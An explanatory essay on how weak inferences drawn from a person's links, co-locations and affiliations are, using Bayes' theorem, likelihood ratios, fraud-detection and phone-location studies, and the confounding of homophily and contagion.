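# How AI systems should report the weakness of inferences drawn from a person's connections

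## Inferring facts about a person from their connections

A network-derived inference is a conclusion about a person based on their links to other people, the places they share with others or the groups they belong to, rather than on their own conduct. A link is any recorded connection between two people, such as a call, a payment or a shared address. Banks draw such inferences to look for fraud, advertisers to choose an audience, and police forces to look for suspects, and AI systems now draw them in bulk.

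A social networking site infers from links when it suggests a school for a woman's profile because most of her friends went there. An advertising firm infers from co-location, meaning presence in the same place at the same time, when it finds the same two phones in the same flat every night and treats their owners as a couple. A political campaign infers from affiliation when it puts a man down as a conservative because his name is on a hunting club's membership list. Any of these guesses could be wrong. The phones may belong to flatmates, and some hunters vote for the left.

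The accuracy of these guesses varies widely, even within one website. In *To join or not to join*, Zheleva and Getoor tried to infer the home countries of 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr, who came from 55 countries. Guessing the most common country for everyone was right 27.7% of the time. Guessing the most common country among each user's friends was barely better, at 28.4%, while using group memberships raised accuracy to 63.5%. When the researchers kept only the most informative groups, chiefly those whose members came mostly from one country, accuracy rose to 83.6%, but they could then make predictions for only about half of the users.

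The friendships contained information about users' countries, but counting friends' countries was a poor way to use it, because only 23.5% of friendships joined two users from the same country. A classifier that learned from which particular accounts a user had befriended was 56.5% accurate. On Facebook profiles of first-year students at a small college, though, no method predicted political views clearly better than always guessing the most common view, which was right 56.5% of the time. A classifier that treated favourite books, films and music as groups scored 45.2%, which was worse than guessing the most common view without using them.

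Researchers have also predicted many traits other than country and politics. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies that predicted 14 attributes from online traces, including religion, health and sexual orientation. The traces included friendship networks, phone location data, check-ins and Wi-Fi traffic. They point out that other people's data may expose a trait that a person has kept private. The person then has little chance to hide the trait or correct a mistake about it.

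### The systems that do it

The oldest systems use written rules. A bank might flag any customer who pays more than a set number of new recipients in a week, or add points to the risk score of anyone who shares an address with a past offender. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) describes rules as still the norm in monitoring for money laundering.

One graph neural network is designed to detect money mules, people who let criminal money pass through their accounts, sometimes without knowing it. This kind of model learns from past cases laid out as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Accounts, transactions, customers, addresses and postal codes are all nodes. The model represents each node as a list of numbers, then updates the list by mixing in the lists of the node's neighbours. After three rounds, an account's list reflects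 nodes up to three steps away, and a final calculation turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The address and postal-code nodes hold no information of their own and only join the accounts that share them. A customer's score can therefore rise because of what other people in the same postal code did.

This can work well. On test data the model found 337 of 373 confirmed mules, compared with 222 to 236 for three models that used each account's own history without its neighbourhood. Ahmad and Deodhar think the gap comes mostly from shared identifiers and from the order of events, which the simpler models also lacked. But the graph model also had a long record of each account's own transactions, so we can learn little from its success about how useful a link is alone. Scoring every node for fraud is now a standard use of the technique, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026)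 covers versions for credit cards, insurance claims and fake reviews.

Language models tend to be used at the end of the process, to summarise a file for the person who has to read it. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring model at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that uses 280 measures per customer. Forty-seven concern the customer's network, for example the number of connected customers who are the subject of suspicious-transaction reports. A language model receives the ten measures that moved the score most and writes an explanation for the analyst. When the team tried three language models on 20 confirmed cases, one of the most common errors was to exaggerate how much a measure had contributed, occasionally by a factor of ten. The explanation can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it was in the original calculation.

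### From the record to the decision

Whatever the system, the inference passes through roughly the same stages, and something can go wrong at each.

1. Record: a database holds an entry, say a payment from one account to another. The entry may be false, or may concern somebody else of the same name.
2. Relationship: a person or a program takes the entry to mean that the two account holders have dealings with each other. The payment may have been for a second-hand bicycle.
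3. Resemblance: the inference assumes that people with this relationship tend to be alike. Often they are, partly through homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties.
4. Probability: a model or a rule turns the resemblance into a figure for this particular person.
5. Displayed statement: the analyst's screen shows a number, a colour, the words "high risk", or a paragraph from a language model.
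6. Decision: the analyst freezes the account, asks for more information or closes the alert.

The analyst often has little to go on besides the displayed statement. If a doubt about the original entry was left out at an earlier stage, the analyst cannot take it into account.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

There is a correct way to get from evidence to a probability, Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The theorem is then a single multiplication:

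posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence. They usually come from a base rate, the share of a stated population that has the property. The medical guide *Likelihood ratios* gives the example of glaucoma, which affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India. Anyone of that age who walks into a general eye clinic there has a 2.5% probability of glaucoma before a doctor asks any questions.

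The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the base rate, expressed as odds, by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Converting those odds back to a probability gives the posterior probability, which is the probability of the claim given both the base rate and the evidence.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a disease that 20% of patients have. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result is three times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (a likelihood ratio of 3). Of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 who are sick and 24 of the 80 who are healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 patients with positive results, or about 43%, are sick. A positive result more than doubles the probability of illness from 20%, but the patient is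 still more likely to be healthy.

In *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2019), a guide for lawyers, the Royal Statistical Society and the Inns of Court College of Advocacy warn that either probability in the ratio would be inadequate and misleading on its own. If 90% of sick patients test positive, a positive result can't be interpreted without knowing what proportion of healthy patients also test positive. Similarly, knowing that most fraudsters have links to other fraudsters doesn't help without knowing what proportion of honest people have links to fraudsters.

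Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that if a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, 10 in 100 of them should have the disease or go on to develop it. A model can be good at ranking people by risk and still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration* compares two British models of cardiovascular risk that ranked patients almost equally well. The well-calibrated model placed 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above the 20% threshold for treatment, while the other overestimated risk and placed 206 there.

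A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. If a bank assigned every customer the average fraud rate, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated on average but would not show which customers were more likely to commit fraud.

### Three ways for evidence to be weak

"The evidence is weak" can mean at least three things, and they call for different responses.

Calling an inference weak can mean that the evidence barely shifts the odds, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The majority country among a Flickr user's friends was roughly this kind of evidence. Someone who started from the overall distribution of countries should have barely changed their estimate of the user's country after learning it.

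Calling an inference weak can also mean that the claim remains improbable because the base rate was very low, even though the evidence shifted the odds a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example. For an American chosen at random from those alive on 1 January 2000, the probability of dying during the year was 0.87%, or odds of about 1 to 114. If the person was 75 or older, the probability was higher. 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. This raises the odds to roughly 1 to 11 and the probability to 8.2%, so the person very probably survived, even though age was strong evidence of death.

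The encyclopedia distinguishes incremental evidence, which is how much an item changes the probability, from total evidence, which is reflected in the resulting probability. Confusing the two produces the base-rate fallacy, and a report could encourage this by omitting the resulting probability. "Ten times more common among those who died" and "an 8% chance of death" are both true of the same person, but a reader who sees only the first is likely to be alarmed.

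The last possibility is that nobody knows how strong the evidence is. The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk received a life sentence in 2003 for murdering patients. Part of the case was a kind of co-location, since she had been on shift when an unusual number of patients died or needed resuscitation. An expert put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 324 million. He had combined the separate probabilities incorrectly, used wrong data about her shifts and assumed that incidents were equally likely on every shift. The statisticians Richard Gill, Piet Groeneboom and Peter de Jong later allowed for natural variation and put the probability of an innocent nurse experiencing so many incidents at 1 in 26. The allegations of poisoning that had also counted against her were discredited too, and an appeals court acquitted her in 2010.

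The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 12 million. Neither is a likelihood ratio, because each covers only the case in which the nurse is innocent. Even the better estimate leaves out how probable the evidence would be if the nurse were guilty.

The same guide for lawyers also describes an English case, *R v T* (2010). A forensic expert had told the court of "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the defendant's trainers made the marks at a murder scene. The expert had based that phrase on a likelihood ratio that the report did not show. The appeal judges held that the underlying figures were not reliable enough, because sufficiently detailed statistics on shoes in Britain did not exist, and they quashed the conviction. The word "moderate" described the strength the expert had calculated, so the jury could not tell from it that the calculation itself was in doubt.

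### A customer with a link to a fraudster

Link evidence can have all of these weaknesses at once. A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 commit fraud. A record links one customer to a known fraudster, and the bank has no other evidence against that customer. How likely is it that this customer is also a fraudster?

The base rate is 0.1%, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Real rates vary with the population counted, but a rate this low is plausible. Ahmad and Deodhar used a set of labelled accounts in which 2.6% were confirmed mules, and they cite work on a Norwegian bank's data in which the share was well under 1%.

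By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds are the likelihood ratio to 999. The set-up does not give that ratio. To calculate it, the bank would need to know what share of its fraudsters have a recorded link to a known fraudster, and what share of its honest customers do. The share of honest customers could be large if the type of link is common, such as an address in the same tower block, or if the known fraudster is a landlord with hundreds of tenants. The ratio also depends on how often the bank's records show a link between people who never had a relationship.

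## From a record to a relationship

A database of payments or phone signals contains events, and somebody has to choose a rule for turning events into relationships. Rules for co-location vary a lot. *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties* (2026), which uses American phone data, counts two people as co-located if both stop within 30 metres of the same social venue and their stops overlap by at least five minutes. *The hierarchical organization of urban social overlap* (2026) requires only that both people appear at the same location within 30 minutes of each other, so one may have left before the other arrived.

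The disaster study leaves out venues near each person's home and workplace, because neighbours and colleagues are there at the same time anyway. The researchers still describe what they measure as opportunities for people to interact, not friendship or communication. If a bank used the same rule and headed the column "associates", it would be claiming that people had a relationship when its data showed only that they had an opportunity to form one.

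### How records go wrong

Phone masts give only a rough location. A network logs which mast a phone used for a call, text or data session, and investigators use the mast's position to estimate the phone's. *Establishing phone-pair co-usage by comparing mobility patterns* (Bosma, Dalm and colleagues, 2020) puts the resulting uncertainty at several kilometres in the countryside and a few hundred metres in cities. A phone doesn't always use the nearest mast, because obstacles, weather and congestion also affect the choice. Two phones on one mast may therefore be far apart. Mast records can also fail to show that two people are together. *Retrieving Similar Trajectories from Cellular Data at City Scale* (2019) gives the example of two people travelling together whose phones, on different carriers, connected to completely different masts.

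In a busy place, strangers are often near each other. Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues (2018) tracked nearly 1,000 students at a Danish university through their phones. In February 2014, 72,570 pairs of students met, judging by their Wi-Fi data, but only 412 pairs phoned each other. Many friends never phone each other, so comparing those two numbers exaggerates how many meetings were between strangers. It is fairer to compare the 93% of pairs who phoned each other in March and also met that month with the roughly 37% of all possible pairs who met in the busiest month. This gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.5, so learning that two students had met was weak evidence that they ever phoned each other.

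The circumstances of a meeting are more informative. Students who phoned or texted each other tended to meet in smaller groups, outside working hours and at times that no class timetable explained. *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data* (Sekara and Lehmann, 2014) found that when two phones detected each other's Bluetooth only weakly, their owners were less likely to be near each other again and less likely to be friends online. A database that records only that two people met leaves out the group size, time and signal strength.

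Sometimes the record concerns the wrong person. A call record identifies a phone number, and investigators have to work out who was using it. *Telephone evidence in criminal proceedings*, a guide from the barristers' chambers Doughty Street, gives the example of a suspect who received an incriminating text from a contact saved as "John". The police may already know a John Smith and suspect him. Ideally they find the phone that sent the text on him when they arrest him. Otherwise they might get its call records and show that it was used to call his mother and his workplace. No rule of law sets a fixed standard of proof for attributing a phone to a person. Even a correct attribution may not cover every call, because families and flatmates share phones.

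Wi-Fi records have a similar problem. *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?* (Malik, Doryab and colleagues, 2020) points out that universities around the world use the network name "eduroam", so two phones that joined a network of that name may have been in different cities.

Records can also be out of date. Two customers may share an address on file because one moved out of a flat and forgot to tell the bank, and the other later moved in. A confidence score for the address match would not help if it measured only how similar the addresses were.

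### Coincidences on Flickr

David Crandall, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues measured how much a few coincidences reveal about a pair of people. *Not-so-confidential confidantes* (2010), Cornell University's announcement of the study, describes a collection of some 38 million photographs that about half a million people had uploaded to Flickr, with the time and place of each. The researchers divided the globe into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, roughly 80 kilometres across at middle latitudes. They counted how often two users had taken photographs in the same cell on the same day, then checked whether the two were contacts on Flickr.

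According to Knight's *Online photo coincidences betray your friends*, two users picked at random had a 0.0134% chance of being contacts, or about 1 in 7,500. The chance was 5% for pairs with three coincidences and nearly 60% for pairs with five. These figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 390 for three coincidences and 11,000 for five.

A likelihood ratio of 390 is very strong evidence, yet with one-degree cells and a one-day window, only 5% of pairs with three coincidences were contacts. The share was higher for smaller areas and shorter periods. It is easy to lose sight of the low figure when reading Cornell's announcement, which says that as few as three co-locations could predict a social connection "with high probability".

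The study may be biased in both directions. Many users keep their contact lists private or don't use the contact feature, so it probably missed some real friendships. People may also take more photographs when they are out with friends, which would make coincidences seem stronger evidence of friendship than they are. On the other hand, thousands of strangers photograph the same concert. The researchers ruled out one kind of reverse causation, in which people befriend someone on Flickr after seeing that they had photographed the same site. They compared photographs taken after a given date only with contacts made before it.

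A bigger difficulty is applying the ratio to anyone else. Most random pairs of Flickr users live far apart and hardly ever coincide, which makes three coincidences remarkable. Two strangers who live in the same region and visit the same sights would coincide more often, so the ratio would probably be much smaller for them.

### Friendship in a fraternity

Malik and colleagues tried to pick out friends among people who were all already close to each other. They analysed nine weeks of data from 48 members of an American undergraduate fraternity. An app logged each member's location and Wi-Fi connections, and in up to three surveys the members said which of the others they considered friends. About 23% of the possible friendships existed, so the starting chance of friendship was more than a thousand times higher than on Flickr. But non-friends also had to attend the fraternity's weekly meeting,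 and some lived in the same house.

The researchers computed 2,513 measures for each pair, such as the typical distance between the two at night and the longest spell they spent within 422 metres of each other. They trained a classifier to predict the survey answers from these measures. Its best result was a Matthews correlation of 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The paper describes this as 30% above a random baseline, which sounds better than it was. The classifier was right about 80.1% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always answering "not friends".

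The classifier found only 21% of the friendships. When it reported one, it was right 69% of the time. It wrongly reported a friendship for 2.8% of non-friends, so a report of friendship had a likelihood ratio of about 7.7. This is useful evidence, but the ratio is far lower than those on Flickr.

Even 0.30 is optimistic for many uses. Researchers usually test a model by cross-validation, fitting it to part of the data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. If they split the data at random, two members' answers about each other can end up in different parts. The location data behind both answers are identical, so the model is effectively tested on data it was fitted to. When the researchers kept all the data on each pair together, the score fell to 0.26. When they trained on the first four weeks and tested on the later ones, it fell to 0.21, and the classifier found only 11% of friendships.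 Using only the 19 most stable measures raised that last score to 0.27.

Earlier work had suggested a much clearer signal. Eagle and Pentland, the first to infer friendships from phone proximity, averaged nine months of data and compared it with friendships that people had reported in the first month, without cross-validation. Malik and colleagues found a similarly clear pattern when they averaged over their whole study, with mutual friends much closer together than other pairs. But the pattern did not work for prediction, because the average hid how much distances varied from week to week. A system judging two people from last month's records can't average out that variation.

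Ties also go out of date. In the fraternity study, about 13% of them changed between one survey and the next, as people became friends or stopped being friends. The location data were almost useless for detecting these changes, with a score of 0.07 at best. So a bank or police force that keeps collecting location data could still fail to notice that a friendship had ended.

Newer models do well at a different task, predicting who is linked to whom. *TraXion* (2026) presents a model that learns from people's visits to places and predicts links between users of the check-in services Foursquare and Gowalla. In tests on Tokyo, Stockholm and Austin, it beat every rival on all nine measures, even methods trained on the social network itself. The paper concludes that co-located visits are enough to recover the links on such platforms. That may be right, but one of the measures is how often a true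 link appears among the model's ten best guesses, and a model can succeed at that while nine of the ten are wrong. In that case, a bank that treated all ten as associates would be flagging mostly strangers.

### Whether two phones had one user

Forensic scientists have worked out likelihood ratios for location data more carefully, though mostly for the claim that two sets of records come from the same person. Galbraith, Smyth and Stern (2020), in *Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of Geolocated Event Data*, developed two approaches. One models the locations directly and compares how probable they are if one person produced both sets with how probable they are if two people did. The other reduces the two sets to a single similarity score, then compares how often same-person pairs and different-person pairs get such a score. They tested both on public tweets with GPS coordinates.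 According to CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, the tweets came from Orange County and Manhattan and covered May 2015 to February 2016.

Bosma and colleagues use a similarity score to link suspects to "burner" phones, the cheap prepaid phones that criminals use for a while and throw away. A suspect often carries a personal phone as well, so the two phones should move together. The method has five steps:

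1. Cut each phone's mast records into tracks running from 7 in the morning to 10 at night, and pair up tracks from the same date.
2. Find every point where a record from one phone comes directly after a record from the other. Note the distance between the masts, the time between the records and the speed these imply.
3. Use a simple statistical model, trained on pairs of phones whose users are known, to give each of these points a score between 0 and 1.
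4. Combine the scores into one similarity score for the pair of tracks, using a second model.
5. Divide the frequency of that score among same-user pairs by its frequency among different-user pairs. The result is the likelihood ratio.

Eighteen employees of the Netherlands Forensic Institute each carried three phones, on three different networks, for at least a week to provide training data. The team tested the method on real call records from 22 volunteers, 15 of whom had two phones. They scored it with the log likelihood ratio cost, where lower is better. A perfect method scores 0, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no evidence either way, scores 1. The method scored 0.47 on both sets of data. Using just the average distance between masts did slightly better on the real records, at 0.42.

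The likelihood ratios ranged from about 1/78 to 57, which the researchers consider fairly weak. If 100 people were equally likely to have used the burner phone, a ratio of 57 would raise the probability for one of them from 1% to about 37%.

The score also doesn't account for how unusual the movements were. Two phones that stay close together get a similar ratio whether they travel around the country or stay in one town, although phones are much less likely to travel around the country together by chance. Bosma and colleagues compare this to treating heights of 230 and 231 centimetres as no stronger evidence of a match than heights of 180 and 181. They partly fixed the problem by discarding tracks with little movement.

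A ratio for "same user" can't be reused for "these two people know each other". Two phones that travel together all day support the claim of one user over that of two unrelated people, but a couple on holiday would produce nearly the same records. Bosma and colleagues warn about this, and expect the same data to give a ratio closer and closer to 1 as the supposed second user changes from a stranger elsewhere in the country to a stranger in the same city, then an acquaintance, then someone close to the suspect. Two good friends in different towns would usually get a ratio well below 1, and rightly, because they are two people, but that isn't evidence against their friendship. A ratio for friendship needs reference data on pairs who are friends and pairs who are not, as in the fraternity study.

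The reference data also have to come from people who behave like those in the case. Leibbrandt (2024), in *A Robustness Analysis of Phone-Pair Co-usage Evaluation Methods using Behavioral Modeling*, simulated people moving around Rotterdam and The Hague with two phones each. When the training and test data came from people who behaved alike, the method of Bosma and colleagues had a cost of only 0.097. The cost rose to 3.15 when Leibbrandt trained the method on people who used their two phones independently and tested it on people who used one phone at home and the other elsewhere. A cost above 1 means that decisions based on the ratios are, on average, worse than decisions made without them.

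A method that used much less of the data was more robust. It uses a single pair of records no more than two minutes apart, so the phones have had little time to move, and a model of which areas each mast covers. Its cost was higher in the basic test, at 0.58, but did not exceed 0.79 in any of the seven simulated populations. However, it gives no answer for the many pairs of phones that have no records so close together, and the cost doesn't reflect this.

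Likelihood ratios for phone data now extend to other claims, such as what a phone's user was doing. *Forensic activity classification* (2026) gives a sample finding in which the phone's data are fifty times as probable if the user was driving as if the user was sitting at home. Readers may not understand the number, but a finding worded this way names both of the claims it compares.

### Errors in the bank's records

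The hypothetical bank needs a likelihood ratio for its link. Suppose 33% of fraudsters have a true tie to a known fraudster, compared with 0.56% of other customers. If the bank could observe ties perfectly, a tie would have a likelihood ratio of 33 divided by 0.56, or about 59.

But the bank has only its records. Suppose they show 90% of true ties, and wrongly show a tie for 0.5% of customers who have none. The proportion of each group with a recorded link is then:

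fraudsters: 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.005 = 0.300

others: 0.0056 × 0.90 + 0.9944 × 0.005 = 0.010

So 30% of fraudsters and 1% of other customers have a recorded link, and the likelihood ratio falls to 30. An error rate of only 0.5% has halved the strength of the evidence. Nearly all honest customers have no tie to a known fraudster, and the errors give about 5,000 of them a false link. Roughly the same number of honest customers have a recorded link that is real.

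Missing some true ties does much less damage. If the records missed 10% of true ties but never showed a false one, the proportion with a recorded link would fall by a tenth in both groups and the ratio would stay at 59. False links are what matter:

| Customers without a tie who wrongly show one | Fraudsters with a recorded link | Others with a recorded link | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
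| 0% | 29.7% | 0.5% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 29.8% | 0.6% | 49 |
| 0.5% | 30.0% | 1.0% | 30 |
| 2% | 31.0% | 2.5% | 12 |

The error rate also probably varies from person to person. If the bank matches people by name, it will make more mistakes about customers with common names. Suppose it wrongly shows a tie for 5% of them. A recorded link for these customers would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 6, so using the bank-wide figure of 30 would overstate the evidence fivefold.

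An analyst can sometimes check the record. If the tie is real, the likelihood ratio goes back up to 59. If the record is wrong and the customer has no tie to any known fraudster, the ratio drops to about 0.67, which makes this customer slightly less likely than average to be a fraudster. The figure of 30 is an average over these two possibilities, which are about equally common among honest customers with a recorded link.

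## Why linked people resemble each other, and what that shows

Suppose the analyst confirms that the customer knows the fraudster. A real tie had a likelihood ratio of 59 in the bank's figures, but the ratio doesn't explain why people who know fraudsters are more often fraudsters themselves. There are three common explanations.

- Homophily would mean that the two were already alike when they met. Both may have been gamblers who were short of money.
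- Contagion is one person's behaviour changing that of someone they are tied to. The fraudster may have recruited the customer.
- A shared environment can affect two people without either affecting the other. A factory closure may have pushed both of them into fraud.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. They might instead have become friends because they both love roller coasters, which attract the kind of people who jump off bridges. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying.

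The explanation matters because restraining Joey makes Ian safer only if there is contagion. Similarly, closing the known fraudster's account might keep the customer honest if the fraudster was recruiting him, but not if both men simply had gambling debts.

Even if one friend changes before the other, the first may not have influenced the second. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have stopped them both from running. Pat gains weight within months and Lee gains it later, so Pat seems to have influenced Lee. Two other students, Cam and Sam, move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery shop and the gym. Cam eats fast food from the start, while Sam holds out until winter and final exams. In both pairs, neither friend caused the other's change.

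Friends are alike in some ways but not others. *Measure of Node Similarity in Multilayer Networks* (2016) compared people connected by phone calls, texts and physical proximity. Those people resembled each other in demographics, behaviour and attitudes, but not in conscientiousness, agreeableness or neuroticism, and they were less alike in openness than chance would suggest. So even when a link is good evidence of someone's age, it may not be evidence of their character.

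### How a hidden trait imitates influence

Shalizi and Thomas show that homophily and contagion are confounded in observational data, which means data from watching people rather than from experiments. They assume that everyone has a lasting trait that nobody has recorded, such as a taste for thrills. The trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. Researchers know who is friends with whom and who jumped when, and want to know whether Joey's jump made Ian more likely to jump. The argument has three steps:

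1. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey is a thrill-seeker.
2. Friends tend to share the trait, so Joey's jump is also evidence that Ian is a thrill-seeker.
3. Thrill-seekers jump more often, so Joey's jump is evidence that Ian will jump.

Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. If Joey does influence him, the data contain both effects. Different mixtures of the two can produce identical data, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help separate them.

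The association can arise without anyone influencing anyone else. In a made-up population, half the people are thrill-seekers, who have a 40% chance of jumping, and the rest have a 10% chance. Two people have a 10% chance of becoming friends if both or neither are thrill-seekers, and a 2% chance otherwise. If we pick two people at random, the chance that one jumps is 25% whether or not the other did. But in five out of six friendships, both friends are thrill-seekers or neither is. Someone whose friend jumped therefore has a 31% chance of jumping, compared with 23% for someone whose friend did not.

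Looking only at friends created this association. Statisticians call the friendship a collider because it is a common effect of two causes, Ian's trait and Joey's. The two traits are unrelated in the whole population but become related once we select pairs who are friends. Any study that compares people with their contacts selects pairs this way.

The usual adjustments don't solve the problem. Researchers often control for how similar two friends were at the start, but Pat and Lee could have weighed the same in September and still both have been about to gain weight. Adding a third friend to the analysis or assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear doesn't help either. To solve it, researchers would need to record every part of the trait that affects behaviour, or every part that affects who befriends whom. For fraud, this might include debts, drug habits and old grudges,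 most of which a bank can't see.

Even very rich data may omit a relevant characteristic. One study that Shalizi and Thomas discuss tracked how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger, and matched people on 46 characteristics to remove the effect of homophily. Shalizi and Thomas consider it high-quality work, but the part it attributed to contagion could still include homophily on a characteristic outside those 46.

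Another way to separate influence from similarity is to look at one-sided friendships. In a 2007 study of obesity, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas showed that an asymmetry can also appear without any influence. They simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody, but a hidden trait affected behaviour and people preferred to name friends near the middle of the range for that trait. The difference between the two directions had the same sign in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when an unbiased test would have given about 50%.

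A bank can't conclude that a fraudster recruited a customer just because the two knew each other and the customer later committed fraud. The fraudster may well have done so, but the bank would need other evidence, such as a message offering the customer a share of the money.

Some recent methods estimate how much hidden homophily it would take to explain an association away. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) measures, as a ratio, how much more often people do something if a contact did it earlier, then divides that ratio by the most that a hidden trait of an assumed strength could contribute to it. If the result is still above 1 after allowing for sampling error, a trait of that strength can't be the whole explanation.

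Clark applied the method to the American bank bailout of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the bailout on 29 September and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members had switched from no to yes. The evidence that members influenced each other remained if hidden homophily was assumed to be mild, but not if it was assumed to be moderate or strong. Politicians who work together tend to share an ideology and worry about similar voters, so I would not assume that the homophily was mild.

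Liu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data*, proposes a method for estimating effects that spread along ties, but it requires data on the characteristics that shape those ties, which Liu accepts is a strong requirement. His example is a service in Uganda that let villagers text local officials anonymously. Village leaders had nearly twice as many ties as other residents, so people with several friends on the service were more often leaders, who might be politically active anyway. In *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026), the results on peer effects in a study of 153 people also changed once the researchers adjusted for hidden homophily.

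### How well ties have predicted traits

A link can be evidence about a person even if nobody knows why. In the made-up example, learning that Joey jumped should raise our estimate for Ian from 25% to 31%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.35. A bank that has measured such a ratio on its own customers can use it for similar customers without deciding whether it comes from homophily, contagion or a shared environment.

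Sometimes ties predict a trait even though friends don't resemble each other. Zheleva and Getoor tried to predict gender on the same college Facebook profiles they had used for political views. In that data, 49.9% of friendships joined two students of the same gender, and guessing that a student had the same gender as most of their friends was right 50.2% of the time, no better than a coin toss. But a classifier that used the identities of a student's friends was right 68.6% of the time.

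Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, explain how this can happen. They studied Facebook friendships from 2005 at 97 American colleges and found that some students had friends mostly of one gender, whatever their own gender was. They call this monophily, or "love of one". If most of a man's friends are women, any given friend of his probably shares the gender of his other friends but not his own.

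At Amherst College, which had almost equal numbers of men and women, women made up 55% of women's friends and men made up 51% of men's friends. Individuals varied around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points by the paper's measure. Having a friend whose own friends are 65% female gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9 for being a woman, but a student with many friends provides many such clues. Altenburger and Ugander also simulated networks that had monophily but no homophily. In those networks, methods that used the genders of a person's friends had no predictive power, while methods that used friends of friends did well.

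Similarly, an honest accountant might have an unusual number of fraudulent clients, perhaps because he asks few questions. A bank customer's payment to him would then be evidence that the customer is a fraudster, even though the accountant is not. A system that looks only for direct links to known fraudsters would miss this evidence.

The largest early test of whether ties reveal a sensitive trait used Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) studied about a million users who had stated whether they wanted to date men, women or both. They combined these answers with gender to make six groups, then hid some users' answers and tried to infer them from the profiles of people up to three steps away in the network.

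Lesbians made up about 2% of these users. At best, about 60% of the women the classifier labelled as lesbian really were, but it found only 2% to 4% of all lesbians. If we take 3% as typical, the classifier would label 100 people out of 100,000 as lesbian. It would be right about 60 of them and wrong about 40, and would miss 1,940 other lesbians. The label had a likelihood ratio of about 70, which makes it strong evidence that someone was lesbian, but its absence was almost no evidence either way.

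Sarigol and colleagues also made predictions about people who had not yet joined, using only the contact lists and profiles of those who had. When a non-user had at least one friend on the site, the prediction was right 52% of the time. Always guessing "heterosexual man" would have done nearly as well, because heterosexual men were 47% of the users who had stated a preference. Gay men were easier to identify if at least a fifth of their friends on the site were also gay men. When the share was a tenth, which was common, the classifier identified only 9% of them.

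How much a person's ties revealed also depended on what other people disclosed. The classifier became much better at identifying gay men as more users stated their preferences, but its results for heterosexual men hardly changed. *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) found that predictions about non-users improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contact lists, and that each increased the effect of the other. A likelihood ratio measured when a network is small may therefore be wrong a few years later.

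Later systems combined ties with other information. Gong and Liu (2018), in *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Social Networks*, used friendships together with the apps, books and films people had reviewed to infer where 1.1 million Google users had lived. They were right for 57% of all users, and for more than 90% of the half for whom the system's confidence was highest. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. Methods that relied on friends alone were less precise.

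### When prediction fails too

A ratio measured in one population may not hold in another. In *Node Attribute Prediction*, Altenburger and Ugander (2018) returned to the Facebook data and tried to predict gender at one college using a model trained at another. The classifier that had worked well within a college failed across colleges because it had learned facts such as "friends of this particular student are usually women", and that student has no counterpart elsewhere. They then tried features that exist at every college, such as how many friends a student has and how many of those friends know each other. A model trained on Amherst with these features predicted gender poorly at every other college they tested.

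Some tests make this problem easy to miss. Earlier researchers trained a model on one month of phone data from MIT and tested it on the next month, treating the two months as different networks. The model could tell business students from others quite well, but both months contained the same people. A bank that tests its system on next month's data from existing customers learns little about how well the system would work in a country where the bank has just opened branches.

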